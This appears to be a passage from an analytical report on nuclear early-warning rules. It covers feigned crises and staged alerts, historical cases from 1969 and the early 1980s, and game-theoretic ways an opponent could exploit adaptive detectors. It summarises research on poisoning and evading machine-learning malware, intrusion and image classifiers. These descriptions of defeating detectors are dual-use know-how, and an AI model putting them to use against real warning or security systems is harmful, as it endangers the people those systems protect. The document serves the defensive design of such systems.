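In the magazine essay *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) argued that accidents don't cause wars, because somebody still has to decide to fight. A meteor on a radar screen or deliberate mischief leads to war only if a government believes that waiting for better evidence would be disastrous. Deterrence therefore has to make war look worse than peace, and also make starting a war look worse than waiting, even to a government that thinks an attack on it may be imminent.

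Schelling distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Keeping bombers in the air may cause more accidents than keeping them on the ground. But a government with bombers already in the air has less reason to hurry when it receives an ambiguous warning, and an opponent who knows this has less reason to fear a hasty decision. Keeping bombers in the air would also make the government less likely to overreact to a feigned crisis.

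Schelling also saw that a crisis can be hard to end. Suppose both sides have put their forces on full alert and now realise that there was no reason to. Each deters the other while it stays on alert, but if one relaxes too soon, the other could take advantage. A government that feigned a crisis can't end it just by dropping the pretence, because the defender's forces are by then on a real alert. Schelling suggested planning in advance for both sides to stand down together, with each government inviting observers to see that the other had nothing to fear.

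### Third parties who provoke a conflict

In the last footnote of his chapter on surprise attack, Schelling credits Arthur Lee Burns with analysing "catalytic war", in which a third country deliberately provokes a war between two others through an act whose author is unclear. This is easier when suspicion is spread among several possible attackers, a problem covered in the earlier section on attribution.

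In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström explain when provocation of this kind should work. In their model, two players, each unsure of the other's preferences, choose between a hawkish and a dovish action, and an extremist can first send a public message. If each player is more inclined to be hawkish when it expects the other to be, an extremist who wants conflict can send a message that makes both of them hawkish. If each is inclined to back down when it expects the other to be hawkish, as in a game of chicken, such an extremist can't manipulate them.

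Which case applies depends partly on the nuclear defender's adjustment rule. Two countries that each raise their readiness whenever the other does create the conditions the hawkish extremist needs. A country that responds by hiding its forces better or telephoning its rival is less useful to the extremist. The model covers choices to be aggressive but not sensors, so it can't be used to estimate how often a false alarm would turn a provoked crisis into a war.

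### The secret American alert of October 1969

From 13 to 30 October 1969, the United States secretly raised the readiness of its nuclear forces. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) describes an operation involving bombers, missile submarines, air defences and warships from the Atlantic to the Sea of Japan. In *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the bomber force to take actions that the Soviet Union could detect but that would not threaten it. The force stopped its training flights, and later orders called for nuclear-armed bombers to patrol over eastern Alaska from 26 October.

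Burr and Kimball believe that President Nixon wanted to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to make concessions. On 17 October Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had spoken of signals around the world meant to "jar" the Soviets and the North Vietnamese.

The alert followed attempts to frighten North Vietnam. Burr and Kimball (2015) report that in February the staff of the Joint Chiefs had proposed "actual or feigned" escalation, including a hint that the United States might use nuclear weapons. That spring and summer the navy practised laying mines so that Hanoi would expect a blockade of its ports. When Hanoi did not give way, Nixon considered a real campaign of mining and bombing, but he dropped it in October and ordered the alert instead.

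The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011), State Department historians with full access to the classified record found no definitive explanation. Another possibility they gave is that Nixon wanted to deter the Soviet Union from attacking China's nuclear facilities during a border dispute. Even General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained afterwards that he couldn't judge the operation's success because he didn't know its objectives.

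#### What Moscow noticed

The Soviet Union seems to have noticed parts of the operation without becoming seriously alarmed. The CIA memorandum *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (27 October 1969) found only one Soviet activity clearly related to the tests, and censors have removed its description. Even that activity might have been a response to other American and NATO exercises. The CIA had seen no general Soviet alert and no reference to the American measures in the Soviet press or diplomacy.

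The movements of two Soviet warships show how hard it was to interpret such reactions. On 21 October they turned back from a planned visit to Egypt and later joined other Soviet ships off Somalia. Three American warships had recently sailed to the same area as part of the readiness test. On 22 October the Joint Chiefs recommended continuing the naval exercise because the Soviet navy had noticed it. But an assassin had killed Somalia's president on 15 October, and a coup had followed on the 21st. The CIA concluded that the Soviet ships were probably reacting partly to the American ones, but in the context of a local crisis rather than a worldwide alert.

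The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Summary of Soviet Reactions to US Operations* (28 October 1969) described Soviet missile, air-defence and ground forces as behaving normally. But it also reported that Soviet ships were following American ones, though some of this had begun in the Mediterranean during an earlier NATO exercise.

These documents record the American view of Soviet behaviour and can't show what Soviet leaders thought. The leaders may have missed the signal, recognised it as a bluff or worried in private. The instruction to avoid threatening actions may also have made the signal too weak to work. If a government would take such modest measures about as often when it planned no attack as when it did, their likelihood ratio is close to 1, and Moscow had little reason to change its assumed attack rate.

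#### The danger to the United States

American officials recognised some of the risk. Pentagon planners rejected extra reconnaissance flights near Soviet territory because they might lead to incidents. A week after the operation began, briefing papers for Defense Secretary Melvin Laird still included the questions of whether the Soviets were detecting it and whether its risks were manageable, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

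The secrecy created another danger, because the senior commanders who carried out the alert did not know its purpose. If Soviet forces had responded with their own alert, American warning staff could have mistaken it for preparation to attack. Under the rule Blair described, such strategic intelligence already counted as one of the two indications NORAD needed. A government that feigns a crisis without telling its own warning crews can therefore make them oversensitive too.

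### American probing near Soviet borders in the early 1980s

The American operations of the early 1980s were more aggressive. Ben Fischer, a CIA historian, describes them in *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997). From February 1981, American aircraft flew towards Soviet airspace at irregular intervals and turned away at the last moment. The navy exercised in waters near the Soviet Union that it had previously avoided. In the spring of 1983, three aircraft carriers and their escorts took part in a large exercise in the North Pacific, and on 4 April navy aircraft flew over a Soviet-held island in the Kuril chain.

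In Fischer's account, the flights were meant to keep Soviet leaders guessing about what the United States would do next and to find weaknesses in their warning system. Unlike the 1969 alert, the flights do not seem to have been tied to a particular demand.

Former American officials recalled that the Soviets switched on radars and put units on alert as the aircraft approached. The Soviet government also formally protested about the flight over the island. In May 1981 the Soviet intelligence services had also begun RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear attack.

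On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet commanders seem to have taken it for an American reconnaissance aircraft. Some writers think that criticism of the local air defences after the April overflight made the commanders quicker to shoot. This is plausible, and would mean that the defenders' loss of patience harmed people who had no part in the quarrel. But the airliner had crossed sensitive military areas at night, so the same commanders might have fired even without the earlier provocation.

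Historians disagree about how afraid Soviet leaders were. Barrett writes in *False Alarms, True Dangers* that they briefly mistook Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, for cover for a nuclear strike. He uses it as an example of a one-sided crisis, which only one government perceives as a crisis. American intelligence analysts concluded in a May 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, but a presidential advisory board criticised that conclusion in 1990 and took the fear seriously. The historian Simon Miles used Soviet-bloc records to argue in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the supposed brush with war never happened.

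The evidence is also insufficient to separate the effect of the flights from that of other events. The United States was about to station missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and President Reagan's speeches were openly hostile. Much of what we know about the flights' purpose comes from officials who spoke about them years later. The naval exercises also had the ordinary military purpose of practising fighting in northern waters.

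### Judging whether a threat is genuine

Feigned crises make threatening behaviour weaker evidence of an attack, just as frequent exercises do around Taiwan. The defender in the example multiplies the odds of attack by about 1,000 in a crisis. If feigned crises have made threats ten times as common when no attack is coming, the defender should multiply the odds by only about 100, and the probability of attack after a weak alarm is then 28%.

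The opponent therefore has to limit how often it feigns a crisis. Once threatening behaviour without an attack is about four times as common as the defender's rule assumed, a defender who has kept count will stop acting on weak alarms. The defender will then also ignore weak alarms in a genuine crisis, which may have been the opponent's aim.

Ken Hendricks and Preston McAfee analysed a similar balance in *Feints* (2006). In their model, an attacker chooses between two targets, and the defender sees its early preparations imperfectly. The attacker sometimes prepares against the target it doesn't intend to attack, even though this wastes resources. The defender knows this, so it can neither fully trust the preparations it sees nor ignore them. A defender facing a feigned crisis has the same difficulty, although the deception is about whether an attack is coming rather than where.

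Counting past crises is too slow when there have been only a few, so the defender also has to examine the current one. A government feigning a crisis needs the defender to notice it, whereas one planning a surprise attack has reason to hide its preparations. Conspicuous threats without the less visible preparations for war are therefore more typical of a bluff, although the absence of preparations is less reassuring when the adversary could attack with missiles that need little preparation.

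The defender can also ask what the opponent would gain from a reaction. A coercer usually wants something and has to communicate it. A threat without a demand may be a test of the defender's reactions, or the demand may not have got through, as may have happened in 1969. If both governments would lose from a confrontation and neither can identify who started it, they should consider whether a third party did. Schelling thought that one government could reduce the danger after an accident by telling the other that it knew the event was an accident and asking it to wait. The same message would help after a provocation, though a government feigning the crisis could send it too.

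None of these signs proves that a threat is empty. A coercer that fails to get its way may decide to attack, and Iraq's build-up in 1990 looked like mere pressure before the invasion of Kuwait. The signs can justify a smaller rise in the assumed rate, but they seldom justify leaving it unchanged.

### What the models of inadvertent war leave out

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated a roughly 50% chance that a long crisis between the superpowers would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack, which could lead to a nuclear war that neither side wanted. They combined NORAD's published false-alarm figures with the assumption that both sides would prepare to launch on warning, meaning before any warheads had landed. They argued that missiles with short flight times would otherwise leave almost no time to decide.

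As Barrett and colleagues point out, that figure is Wallace and colleagues' estimate of the chance of a serious false alarm that crews would fail to resolve in time, when leaders might face great pressure to launch. It is not the probability of war, and Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises occur.

Barrett and colleagues assumed that the chance of a US–Russian crisis was between 0 and 6% a year, most likely 2%, and that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. They got the 2% by counting the Cuban missile crisis as the only such crisis in 50 years. They treated false alarms as independent random events, used the rates seen in the American system from 1977 to 1983, and assumed that the Russian system behaved similarly. They then ran the model 10,000 times, varying the uncertain quantities.

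| Assumption about calm periods | Mean annual probability of a mistaken launch | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would never launch | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The wide ranges show that the data leave much uncertain. Even so, the model implies that about half of the risk arises in crises, although its average assumptions put the two countries in crisis for only about 14 hours a year. It also implies about four mistaken launches, or somewhat more, for every ten crises. This figure is very high, in large part because the model treats all launch probabilities in a crisis as equally likely, so the comparison between calm and crisis is more useful than either absolute number.

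Both models take crises as given. Wallace and colleagues begin with a crisis already under way, and Barrett and colleagues treat the probability of a crisis as independent of everything else in their model. If an opponent can produce a crisis, the historical frequency of crises reflects only how often past governments found one useful or entered one by accident.

Feigned crises could greatly increase the risk of a mistaken launch. In Barrett and colleagues' model, this risk is roughly proportional to the probability of a crisis when leaders never launch in calm periods. If someone feigned one additional crisis every ten years, each as dangerous as a genuine one, the average annual probability of a crisis would rise from 2.7% to 12.7%, and the mean probability of a mistaken launch would rise from about 1% to nearly 5%. If leaders might also launch in calm periods, the mean probability of a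 mistaken launch would rise from about 2% to 6%. Shorter or less convincing crises would add less risk.

A feigned crisis may also raise the false-alarm rate, because extra flights and naval exercises near the defender's borders give its crews more ambiguous activity to interpret. If the crisis doubled the rate of unresolved false alarms, it would roughly double the added risk. The estimate by Wallace and colleagues already assumes a crisis, but it would also rise, because the opponent can affect how long the crisis lasts and how many confusing signals arrive during it.

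These models may understate the danger from third parties. Barrett and colleagues estimated that ordinary false alarms produce the most serious level of mistaken warning at a median rate of about 1 in 100 years, compared with about 6 in 10,000 years for nuclear terrorism. But they assumed that terrorists would not time an attack to coincide with a crisis, and they acknowledged that an intelligent adversary might try to bring one about. Such an adversary could raise tensions between two nuclear powers and wait for one of them to mistake an ordinary false alarm for a missile attack, without having to imitate an attack itself.

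Longer decision times would reduce the danger from both genuine and feigned crises. In the version of Barrett and colleagues' model where leaders never launch in calm periods, the median risk falls from 0.3% to 0.03% a year if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. The distance gives crews more time to identify a false alarm, and they don't first have to work out whether the crisis is real.

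## Working out how an opponent would exploit a given rule

Staged alerts, attacks timed for calm and feigned crises all work by changing what goes into the defender's adjustment rule. A designer can look for such openings before the rule enters service by examining it from the opponent's side:

1. Write the rule down so precisely that two people with the same facts would arrive at the same assumed attack rate. Include unwritten habits, such as discounting any exercise that takes place every autumn.
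2. List every input to the rule, including those that depend on somebody's judgement.
3. Mark the inputs the opponent can change, and estimate what each change would cost it, in the same units as its gains and losses from attacking.
4. Compare the plans open to the opponent, including attacking at once and doing nothing. The most valuable plan is its best response.
5. Recalculate the share of attacks answered and the number of false alarms, assuming that the opponent follows that plan.

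### A rule that learns from past alerts

Thirteen staged alerts can defeat the rule that cuts the assumed attack rate by a tenth after each alert that ends without an attack. The rule uses the number of past alerts and how they ended. The opponent controls both, because it can start an alert when it likes and decides whether an attack follows. It can't change the size of the cut or the 50% action threshold, and has to infer them.

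For the attacker from the earlier sections, who gains 3 from an unanswered attack, loses 1 from an answered one and gets 0 by holding back, an attack is worth −0.96 at once and 0.6 after 13 quiet alerts. Twelve alerts would achieve nothing. If each alert costs $c$, the plan pays when

$$0.60-13c>0\quad\Rightarrow\quad c<0.046$$

That limit is about 1.5% of the gain from an unanswered attack. Only the extra cost of staging counts, so an army that would have held the exercise anyway may spend very little more to hold it near the border.

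Under this best response, the system answers only 60% of attacks, down from 99%. The chance of a needless response also falls, from about 1 in 1,000 per window to 1 in a million. A supervisor who tracked only false alarms would therefore see a thousandfold improvement while the opponent was preparing to attack.

The break-even cost changes with the opponent's circumstances:

| Opponent's circumstances | Alerts staged | Most that each alert can cost |
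|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule and can hold back | 13 | 0.046 |
| Will attack in any case | 13 | 0.12 |
| Is only 80% sure of the rule | 13 | 0.022 |
| Same, but stages enough alerts to be certain | 27 | 0.022 |
| Has a 5% chance of exposure at each alert | Up to 13 | 0.032 |
| Teaches the defender something with each alert | 11 | 0.015 |

An opponent that will attack in any case compares 0.6 with −0.96 instead of 0, so it will pay more for the same improvement.

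In the next two rows, the opponent may have misjudged the rule. It thinks there is a 20% chance that each quiet alert cuts the rate by only a twentieth, in which case the defender would act on weak alarms until the 27th alert. Attacking after 13 alerts is then worth 0.6 with 80% probability and −0.96 with 20%, an average of 0.29 before the cost of the alerts. If the opponent were less than about 62% sure of its original reading of the rule, attacking after 13 alerts would have a negative expected value even if the alerts were free. But if each alert costs less than 0.022, the opponent does better to stage 27, which work under either version of the rule. Doubt therefore leads it to stage more alerts when they cost less than this and none when they cost more.

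Watching the defender won't remove that doubt, because nothing visible happens when the assumed rate passes the critical point. The rule changes only what the defender does after a weak alarm, and 13 one-window alerts have a 1.3% chance of producing a weak alarm by accident.

Staging alerts can also expose the opponent. If each alert carries a 5% chance of exposure, the opponent completes the series only about half the time. In the last row, the defender learns from each alert how the opponent moves its forces, so one more percentage point of attacks sets off a strong alarm instead of a weak one. Weak alarms then become poorer evidence of an attack, so the rule discards them after 11 alerts. By then, strong alarms accompany 71% of attacks, and attacking is worth only 0.16.

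The penalty for an answered attack matters more than any of this. If it is 2 instead of 1, an attack that the defender answers 60% of the time is worth nothing to the opponent, who then has no reason to stage any series of alerts.

### A rule driven by crisis indicators

Now suppose the rule ignores past alerts and counts three indicators: hostile public statements, submarines leaving port, and the mobilisation of ground troops. When enough of them are present it assumes an attack rate of 1%, and otherwise 1 in 100,000. The opponent controls all three, at different costs. These figures are invented:

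| Indicator | Cost of faking it | Cost of avoiding it before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile statements | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Submarines at sea | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Mobilised troops | 0.20 | 0.50 |

An adversary can fake preparations for an attack with little sacrifice, because submarines can sail and return. Attacking without those preparations has serious drawbacks, because submarines left in port may not survive retaliation and unmobilised troops can't follow up an attack.

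An opponent planning a surprise attack has to keep the number of active indicators below the rule's threshold, while one feigning a crisis has to reach it. Either will use the indicators that are easiest to manipulate.

| Indicators required for the crisis setting | Value of a surprise attack | Cost of feigning a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| All three | +0.59 | 0.26 |
| Any two | +0.29 | 0.06 |
| Any one | −0.21 | 0.01 |

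An opponent can defeat a rule that requires all three indicators by keeping its public statements polite, and the defender then answers only 60% of attacks. A rule that requires only one indicator deters this attacker, but it lets anyone create a crisis by giving a speech. Over ten days on the crisis setting, the defender has a 63% chance of at least one needless response. If the costs in the table cover ten days, feigning a crisis is worthwhile for an opponent that values a needless response at more than 0.41 under the three-indicator rule, or more than 0.016 under the one-indicator rule.

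These results would change if the list included an indicator that the opponent doesn't control. In October 1973, for instance, the Soviet Union flew Soviet families out of Egypt, which undermined Egypt's pretence that it was only holding an exercise.

### What automation adds

Human crews apply such rules unevenly. One officer discounts an alert that another takes seriously, and an opponent can't know who will be on duty. A machine that recalibrates itself applies its rule the same way every time, so what an opponent infers about the rule on one occasion holds on the next.

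It also works faster. Egypt's exercises came about once a year, but a program that treated each of the example detector's windows as a separate alert could go through 13 in just over three hours, before anyone had reviewed the change. A program's consistency does help the designer, who can run the five steps on it exactly but only roughly on a group of officers.

Automatic recalibration often relies on a standard correction for changes in base rates. Machine-learning researchers call such a change *label shift* or *prior shift*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a medical classifier during an outbreak. More patients have the disease, so the classifier should diagnose it more readily from the same symptoms.

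The correction can estimate the new rate without anyone checking individual cases. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) sets out the usual method, which works backwards from the classifier's known error rates. For a detector with detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $a$ that gives alarms in a share $f$ of windows, it reduces to

$$\text{estimated attack rate}=\frac{f-a}{d-a}$$

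This is valid only if signals look the same as they did before, both when there is an attack and when there is not. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states this assumption and tests a new version of the method on two standard image datasets, where nothing reacts to the classifier.

An opponent can break the assumption by provoking extra alarms during quiet periods. The example detector gives about one false alarm in ten days. If four alarms occur in that time, the formula gives an attack rate of 0.30%, which is high enough for the defender to act on the next weak alarm. Chance alone produces four or more alarms in about 2% of ten-day periods. An opponent that provokes three extra alarms, perhaps with test launches, raises that share to 63%. The formula counts the provoked alarms as attacks because it does not account for provocation.

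The opponent can also change how its attacks look to the detector. If a new method sets off the detector half the time instead of 99% of the time, the formula counts only about half of the attacks. This matters mostly in fields such as computer security, where attacks are common enough to count.

*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes change in the data used to detect cyberattacks as permanent and partly adversarial, affecting both the attacks and the background. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) shows more generally that when people adapt to a classifier, both the mix of signals and what a given signal implies can change. In that case, correcting the base rate alone is not enough.

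### Detection games

Theorists model a detector facing someone who tries to mislead it as a *detection game*. Recent versions give the adversary a great deal of information. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026), the adversary knows the true situation and has seen all the detector's past samples and internal states when it chooses the probabilities that generate the next sample. Even a well-informed adversary does not necessarily win. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025) gives a test whose upper bounds on false alarms and missed detections both shrink exponentially as samples accumulate, whatever strategy the model allows the adversary.

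An older model, in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018), comes closest to an opponent that both stages alerts and conceals attacks. Its attacker interferes whether or not an attack is under way, to cause false alarms as well as missed detections. Tondi, Merhav and Barni give the example of computer networks, where an intruder may disguise malicious traffic or flood the detector with harmless traffic that it mistakes for an attack.

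Tondi and colleagues model a defender who sees a long record of signals from one of two known sources, one normal and one abnormal. The attacker may alter the record up to a fixed limit, which can differ between the two cases. To keep the problem tractable, the researchers assume that the defender judges only by how often each kind of signal occurs and ignores the order, much like a defender who treats alerts as exchangeable.

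Their main theorem is that, for very long records, one strategy is best for the attacker whatever rule the defender uses. The attacker chooses at random among the patterns of frequencies it can produce. The number of such patterns grows slowly with the length of the record, while the probability of error shrinks exponentially, so choosing at random has little effect on the attacker's long-run success. The attacker doesn't need to know the defender's rule or the two sources.

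The theorem's guarantee is much weaker for short records. With two kinds of signal and 100 observations, the proof shows only that the random strategy causes errors at least about one ten-thousandth as often as the best tailored one. The random strategy may do far better than that, but the theorem doesn't show that an attacker loses little by not knowing the rule over a few dozen alerts.

If the defender sets a ceiling on false alarms and then minimises missed detections, it also has a rule that is best whatever the attacker does. That rule raises an alarm only if the record is hard to explain even as a normal one that the attacker has altered. If the defender weighs the two errors against each other, it must predict the attacker's strategy correctly to choose the best rule. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) reviews a similar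 model for sensor networks, in which the defender can also disregard what the adversary is doing. Both models have a known limit on how much the adversary can falsify, but a defender facing a foreign army would have to guess that limit.

Another theorem gives the conditions under which watching for longer doesn't help the defender. Suppose troops move near the border on 10% of days in normal times and 40% of days before an attack. If the opponent can fake movements on 20% of normal days and hide them on 10% of the days before an attack, the defender will see movement on 30% of days in both cases and can't distinguish them by counting for longer. Under a natural measure of distortion, only the total of faked and hidden movements matters, here 30 percentage points, so an opponent who is poor at hiding movements can make up for it by faking more.

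*Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) models an attacker who has to pay to disguise an attack. The attacker chooses among methods that produce different patterns of signals, and some methods cost more than others. It wants both to avoid detection and to save money, so its loss isn't exactly the defender's gain, which makes the game non-zero-sum. The defender minimises a weighted sum of false alarms and missed detections.

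Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that the game has a possibly mixed equilibrium in which the defender compares likelihoods much as in ordinary statistics. As the number of observations grows, the attacker's choice settles near its easiest method, because disguise is no longer worth the effort against so much evidence. The defender's errors then shrink as fast as if the attacker used only that method. These large-sample results require that there be a single easiest method and that every method look more like it than like normal behaviour.

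In one numerical example, a signal is present half the time in normal conditions and 90% of the time under the cheapest method of attack, but the attacker can pay to lower that to as little as 60%. The defender then needs about three and a half times as many observations to reduce its errors by the same amount.

This model shows how an attacker would disguise itself, which helps with the costs in step three. But it treats the probability that an attacker is present as a fixed input, so a designer still needs something like the police game to work out whether and when the opponent would attack.

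In both games the defender decides after a set number of observations. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) describes another game, in which the defender must tell a spy from an ordinary spammer by the servers each attacks. Researchers found empirically that a stable pair of strategies was unlikely when the defender always watched for the same length of time, but likely when it watched longer in doubtful cases. A fixed period may give the spy a definite point to plan around, as the thirteenth alert does.

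### Experiments on detectors that adjust themselves

Experiments with malware filters and image classifiers show that an attacker can mislead an adaptive system with chosen inputs, but the attempt can backfire. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked a malware filter together with a second program that picks out unusual files. In one data set, the second program sent the 500 most unusual of about 6,200 new files to a human analyst, and the defender later retrained both programs on files selected this way. The attacker knew a tenth of the original training files.

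When the attacker only had to evade the filter, small changes got just under 80% of malicious files through, and the largest changes got between 96% and 100% through. When it also had to evade the analyst, larger changes sometimes reduced its success because they made the files look unlike anything the defender had seen. Adding more misleading files to the retraining data could also reduce its success, although the attacker had the advantage of supplying every new training file in the experiment. Staged alerts may have a similar limit, because an overly elaborate exercise encourages closer scrutiny.

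Other attacks are hard to notice from overall statistics. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studied image classifiers that update themselves on incoming pictures without being told the correct answers. The attacker supplied some of the pictures and knew the original model, but not how it updated itself. The classifiers put about 90% of the pictures carrying the attacker's chosen mark into the category the attacker wanted, while the overall mix of answers stayed close to normal. A supervisor who checked only the total number of alarms could likewise miss that a warning system had stopped reacting to one kind of signal.

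Programs that watch for changes in the data are an uncertain safeguard. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested network-intrusion detectors that learn continuously and found that the number of changes such a program reported under attack varied greatly with the type of detector and the type of attack.

An attacker can also corrupt a detector's training data before the detector enters service. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden weakness in intrusion detectors by altering as little as one training record in 100,000. A warning program trained on past alerts is similarly vulnerable if the opponent staged some of them.

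Earlier work gives reasons not to exaggerate this danger. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) summarises studies in which a few chosen inputs badly degraded self-updating classifiers. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that such studies gave the attacker too much access, for example to other users' inputs or the model's current state. They removed these advantages and designed stronger attacks to compensate. On one set of degraded photographs, the error rate of the simplest self-updating classifier still rose from 20% to 74%. Two better-built classifiers, which average their changes over time, started at about 16% and never exceeded 20% when the attack was spread evenly.

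A classifier that didn't update itself got 44% of the same photographs wrong. Under attack, updating was therefore worse than not updating for the simplest design, but much better for the other two.

None of these experiments involved missile warning. An image classifier receives thousands of inputs, many from strangers, whereas each staged alert requires real forces and may take weeks. The experiments show that an adaptive rule can have these weaknesses, but not how often a government could exploit them.

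### Whether real opponents plan so finely

The historical cases partly support the objection that governments seldom know each other's rules and don't count to 13. Egypt probably didn't stage its spring alert in 1973, and a week into the secret American alert of 1969 the Pentagon was still asking whether Moscow had noticed it. In the laboratory inspection games, people responded to incentives only roughly and learned slowly. Attackers have more opportunities in computer security, but even there, *METANOIA* (2025) notes, an intruder who wants to look normal in a system's logs has to coordinate its actions carefully and still achieve its aim.

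Malware developers are the best counterexample. According to earlier research cited in *Trident* (2026), they often submit early versions of their programs to public detection services, read the results and revise the code until nothing detects it. This is step four done by trial and error, but each trial is almost free and gives an immediate result. A nuclear attacker can't rehearse the attack itself, and it learns from a protective response only that the defender reacted, not how close the defender was to ignoring the signal.

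Governments probe each other's defences where they can, as the United States did with its flights near Soviet borders in the early 1980s. A rule whose effects are visible from outside is easier for an opponent to learn than one that changes only how a crew interprets what is on a screen.

How much the opponent needs to know also depends on the rule. To exploit the rule that learns from past alerts, it has to estimate the size of the cut, the starting rate and the threshold, and a mistake may turn a gain of 0.6 into a loss of 0.96. It needs to know only that threats make people suspicious to exploit the rule that waits for three crisis indicators. The sceptic's argument is therefore much stronger against a plan to exploit the first rule than against a plan to exploit the second.

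The most helpful evidence would come from the opponent, such as captured plans or archives that show what its officers believed about the defender's procedures. A defender could also check whether the opponent's exercises changed after the defender visibly changed its own readiness rules, though both changes might be responses to the same political events. Neither kind of evidence is likely to arrive in time for the designer of a nuclear warning system.

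The payoffs give some guidance in the meantime. Under either example rule, the defender still answers 60% of attacks, so a state won't attack if its loss from an answered attack would be more than two thirds of its gain from an unanswered one, however well it knows the rule. That probably rules out a full nuclear attack in most circumstances, but it doesn't rule out a limited attack with a smaller penalty, or a feigned crisis, which needs no attack.

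## Choosing a rule that holds when the opponent knows it

Both example rules in the previous section failed because an opponent could work out when the defender would ignore a weak alarm. A designer can either hide the rule or choose one that still works when the opponent knows it. The table compares the main options, using the example detector, a 50% action threshold, and the attacker who gains 3 from an unanswered attack and loses 1 from an answered one. A *false response* is a protective response when there is no attack.

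| Option | Staged alerts | Attack timed for calm | Feigned crisis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant low rate | No effect | Calm is no better than any other time | No effect | Answers only 60% of attacks, even in a crisis |
| Fixed limit on false alarms | No effect while the limit stays fixed | Calm is no better than any other time | No effect | The right limit depends on the attacker |
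| Least favourable rate | No effect | Calm is no better than any other time | No effect | About 360 false responses a year |
| Floor of 0.3% | Fail | Loses its advantage | Adds no false responses | About 36 false responses a year |
| Ceiling of 0.2% | No help | No help | Fails | Answers only 60% of attacks in a real crisis |
| Weighting signs by cost of faking | Cost more | Costs more | Costs more | Few such signs before a missile attack |
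| Random response to 39% of weak alarms | Fail | Loses its advantage | No effect if the share stays the same | About 14 false responses a year |
| Secrecy | Harder to plan | Little help | Little help | A hidden rule can't deter |

### Rules that ignore the circumstances

A defender who never changes the assumed attack rate gives the opponent nothing to manipulate. But a defender who kept the calm rate all year would have answered only 60% of past attacks, compared with 95% under the rule that switches between calm and crisis rates. If crises take up three days a year, keeping the calm rate avoids only about one false response every three years.

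*Neyman-Pearson detection* does not need an assumed attack rate. The designer limits the probability of a false alarm and then detects as many attacks as possible within that limit. Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022) explain this approach in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*. With the example detector, a limit of one false response a year allows the defender to act on every strong alarm and 2.6% of weak ones. The defender then responds to 61% of attacks, and an attack is still worth 0.56 to the attacker. With a limit of one a month, the defender responds to 73%, and an attack is worth 0.09. Attacking stops being worthwhile only at about 14 false responses a year.

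So the designer still has to make a judgement about the opponent, but now does so when choosing the limit. A defender who acts on some weak alarms and ignores others behaves as if the attack rate were exactly 1 in 391, the rate at which acting and ignoring are equally good.

Hu and colleagues note that when a missed detection is the more serious error, the designer can instead set a limit on missed detections and minimise false alarms within it. This suits deterrence better, because the attacker's payoffs determine the limit. To deter the example attacker, the defender has to respond to at least 75% of attacks.

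A false-alarm limit also has to stay fixed in practice. If an opponent provokes extra alarms with test launches, and the crew demands stronger evidence to bring the yearly total back under the limit, the launches have had the same effect as staged alerts.

Hu and colleagues mainly study an attacker who disguises attacks by altering the messages that reach the detector, and who incurs a penalty that grows with the alteration. Their equations imply that a detector that catches 90% of undisguised attacks might still catch 77% of disguised ones, but only 6% if the penalty were a fifth as large. A detector designed for this manipulation does better than one that isn't, though worse than it would with no attacker. But it does so by checking the messages against a known prior, so the designer still has to assume an attack rate.

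#### Planning for the least favourable rate

*Minimax* detection assumes the worst possible attack rate. Purdue University's *Session 19*, a lecture on radar detection, describes an adversary who knows which detector the designer would use for each prior and picks the prior that causes the largest average loss. The designer finds that prior and builds the best detector for it. The average loss then never exceeds a known amount, whatever the true rate.

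The guarantee holds, but the minimax rule makes the defender behave strangely in the example. Suppose a needless response and an unanswered attack each count as a loss of 1. A defender who acts on every alarm has an expected loss of 1% in a window with an attack and 0.1% in a window without one. The minimax rule reduces the larger loss until the two are equal, by having the defender also respond at random in 0.9% of the windows without an alarm. Both expected losses are then 0.99%, and the defender makes about 360 false responses a year.

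The least favourable rate here is an attack in 99% of windows. An opponent could produce it only by attacking almost continuously, which would be disastrous for the opponent too. In calm times, the minimax rule's average loss is about 2,000 times that of the ordinary calm rule.

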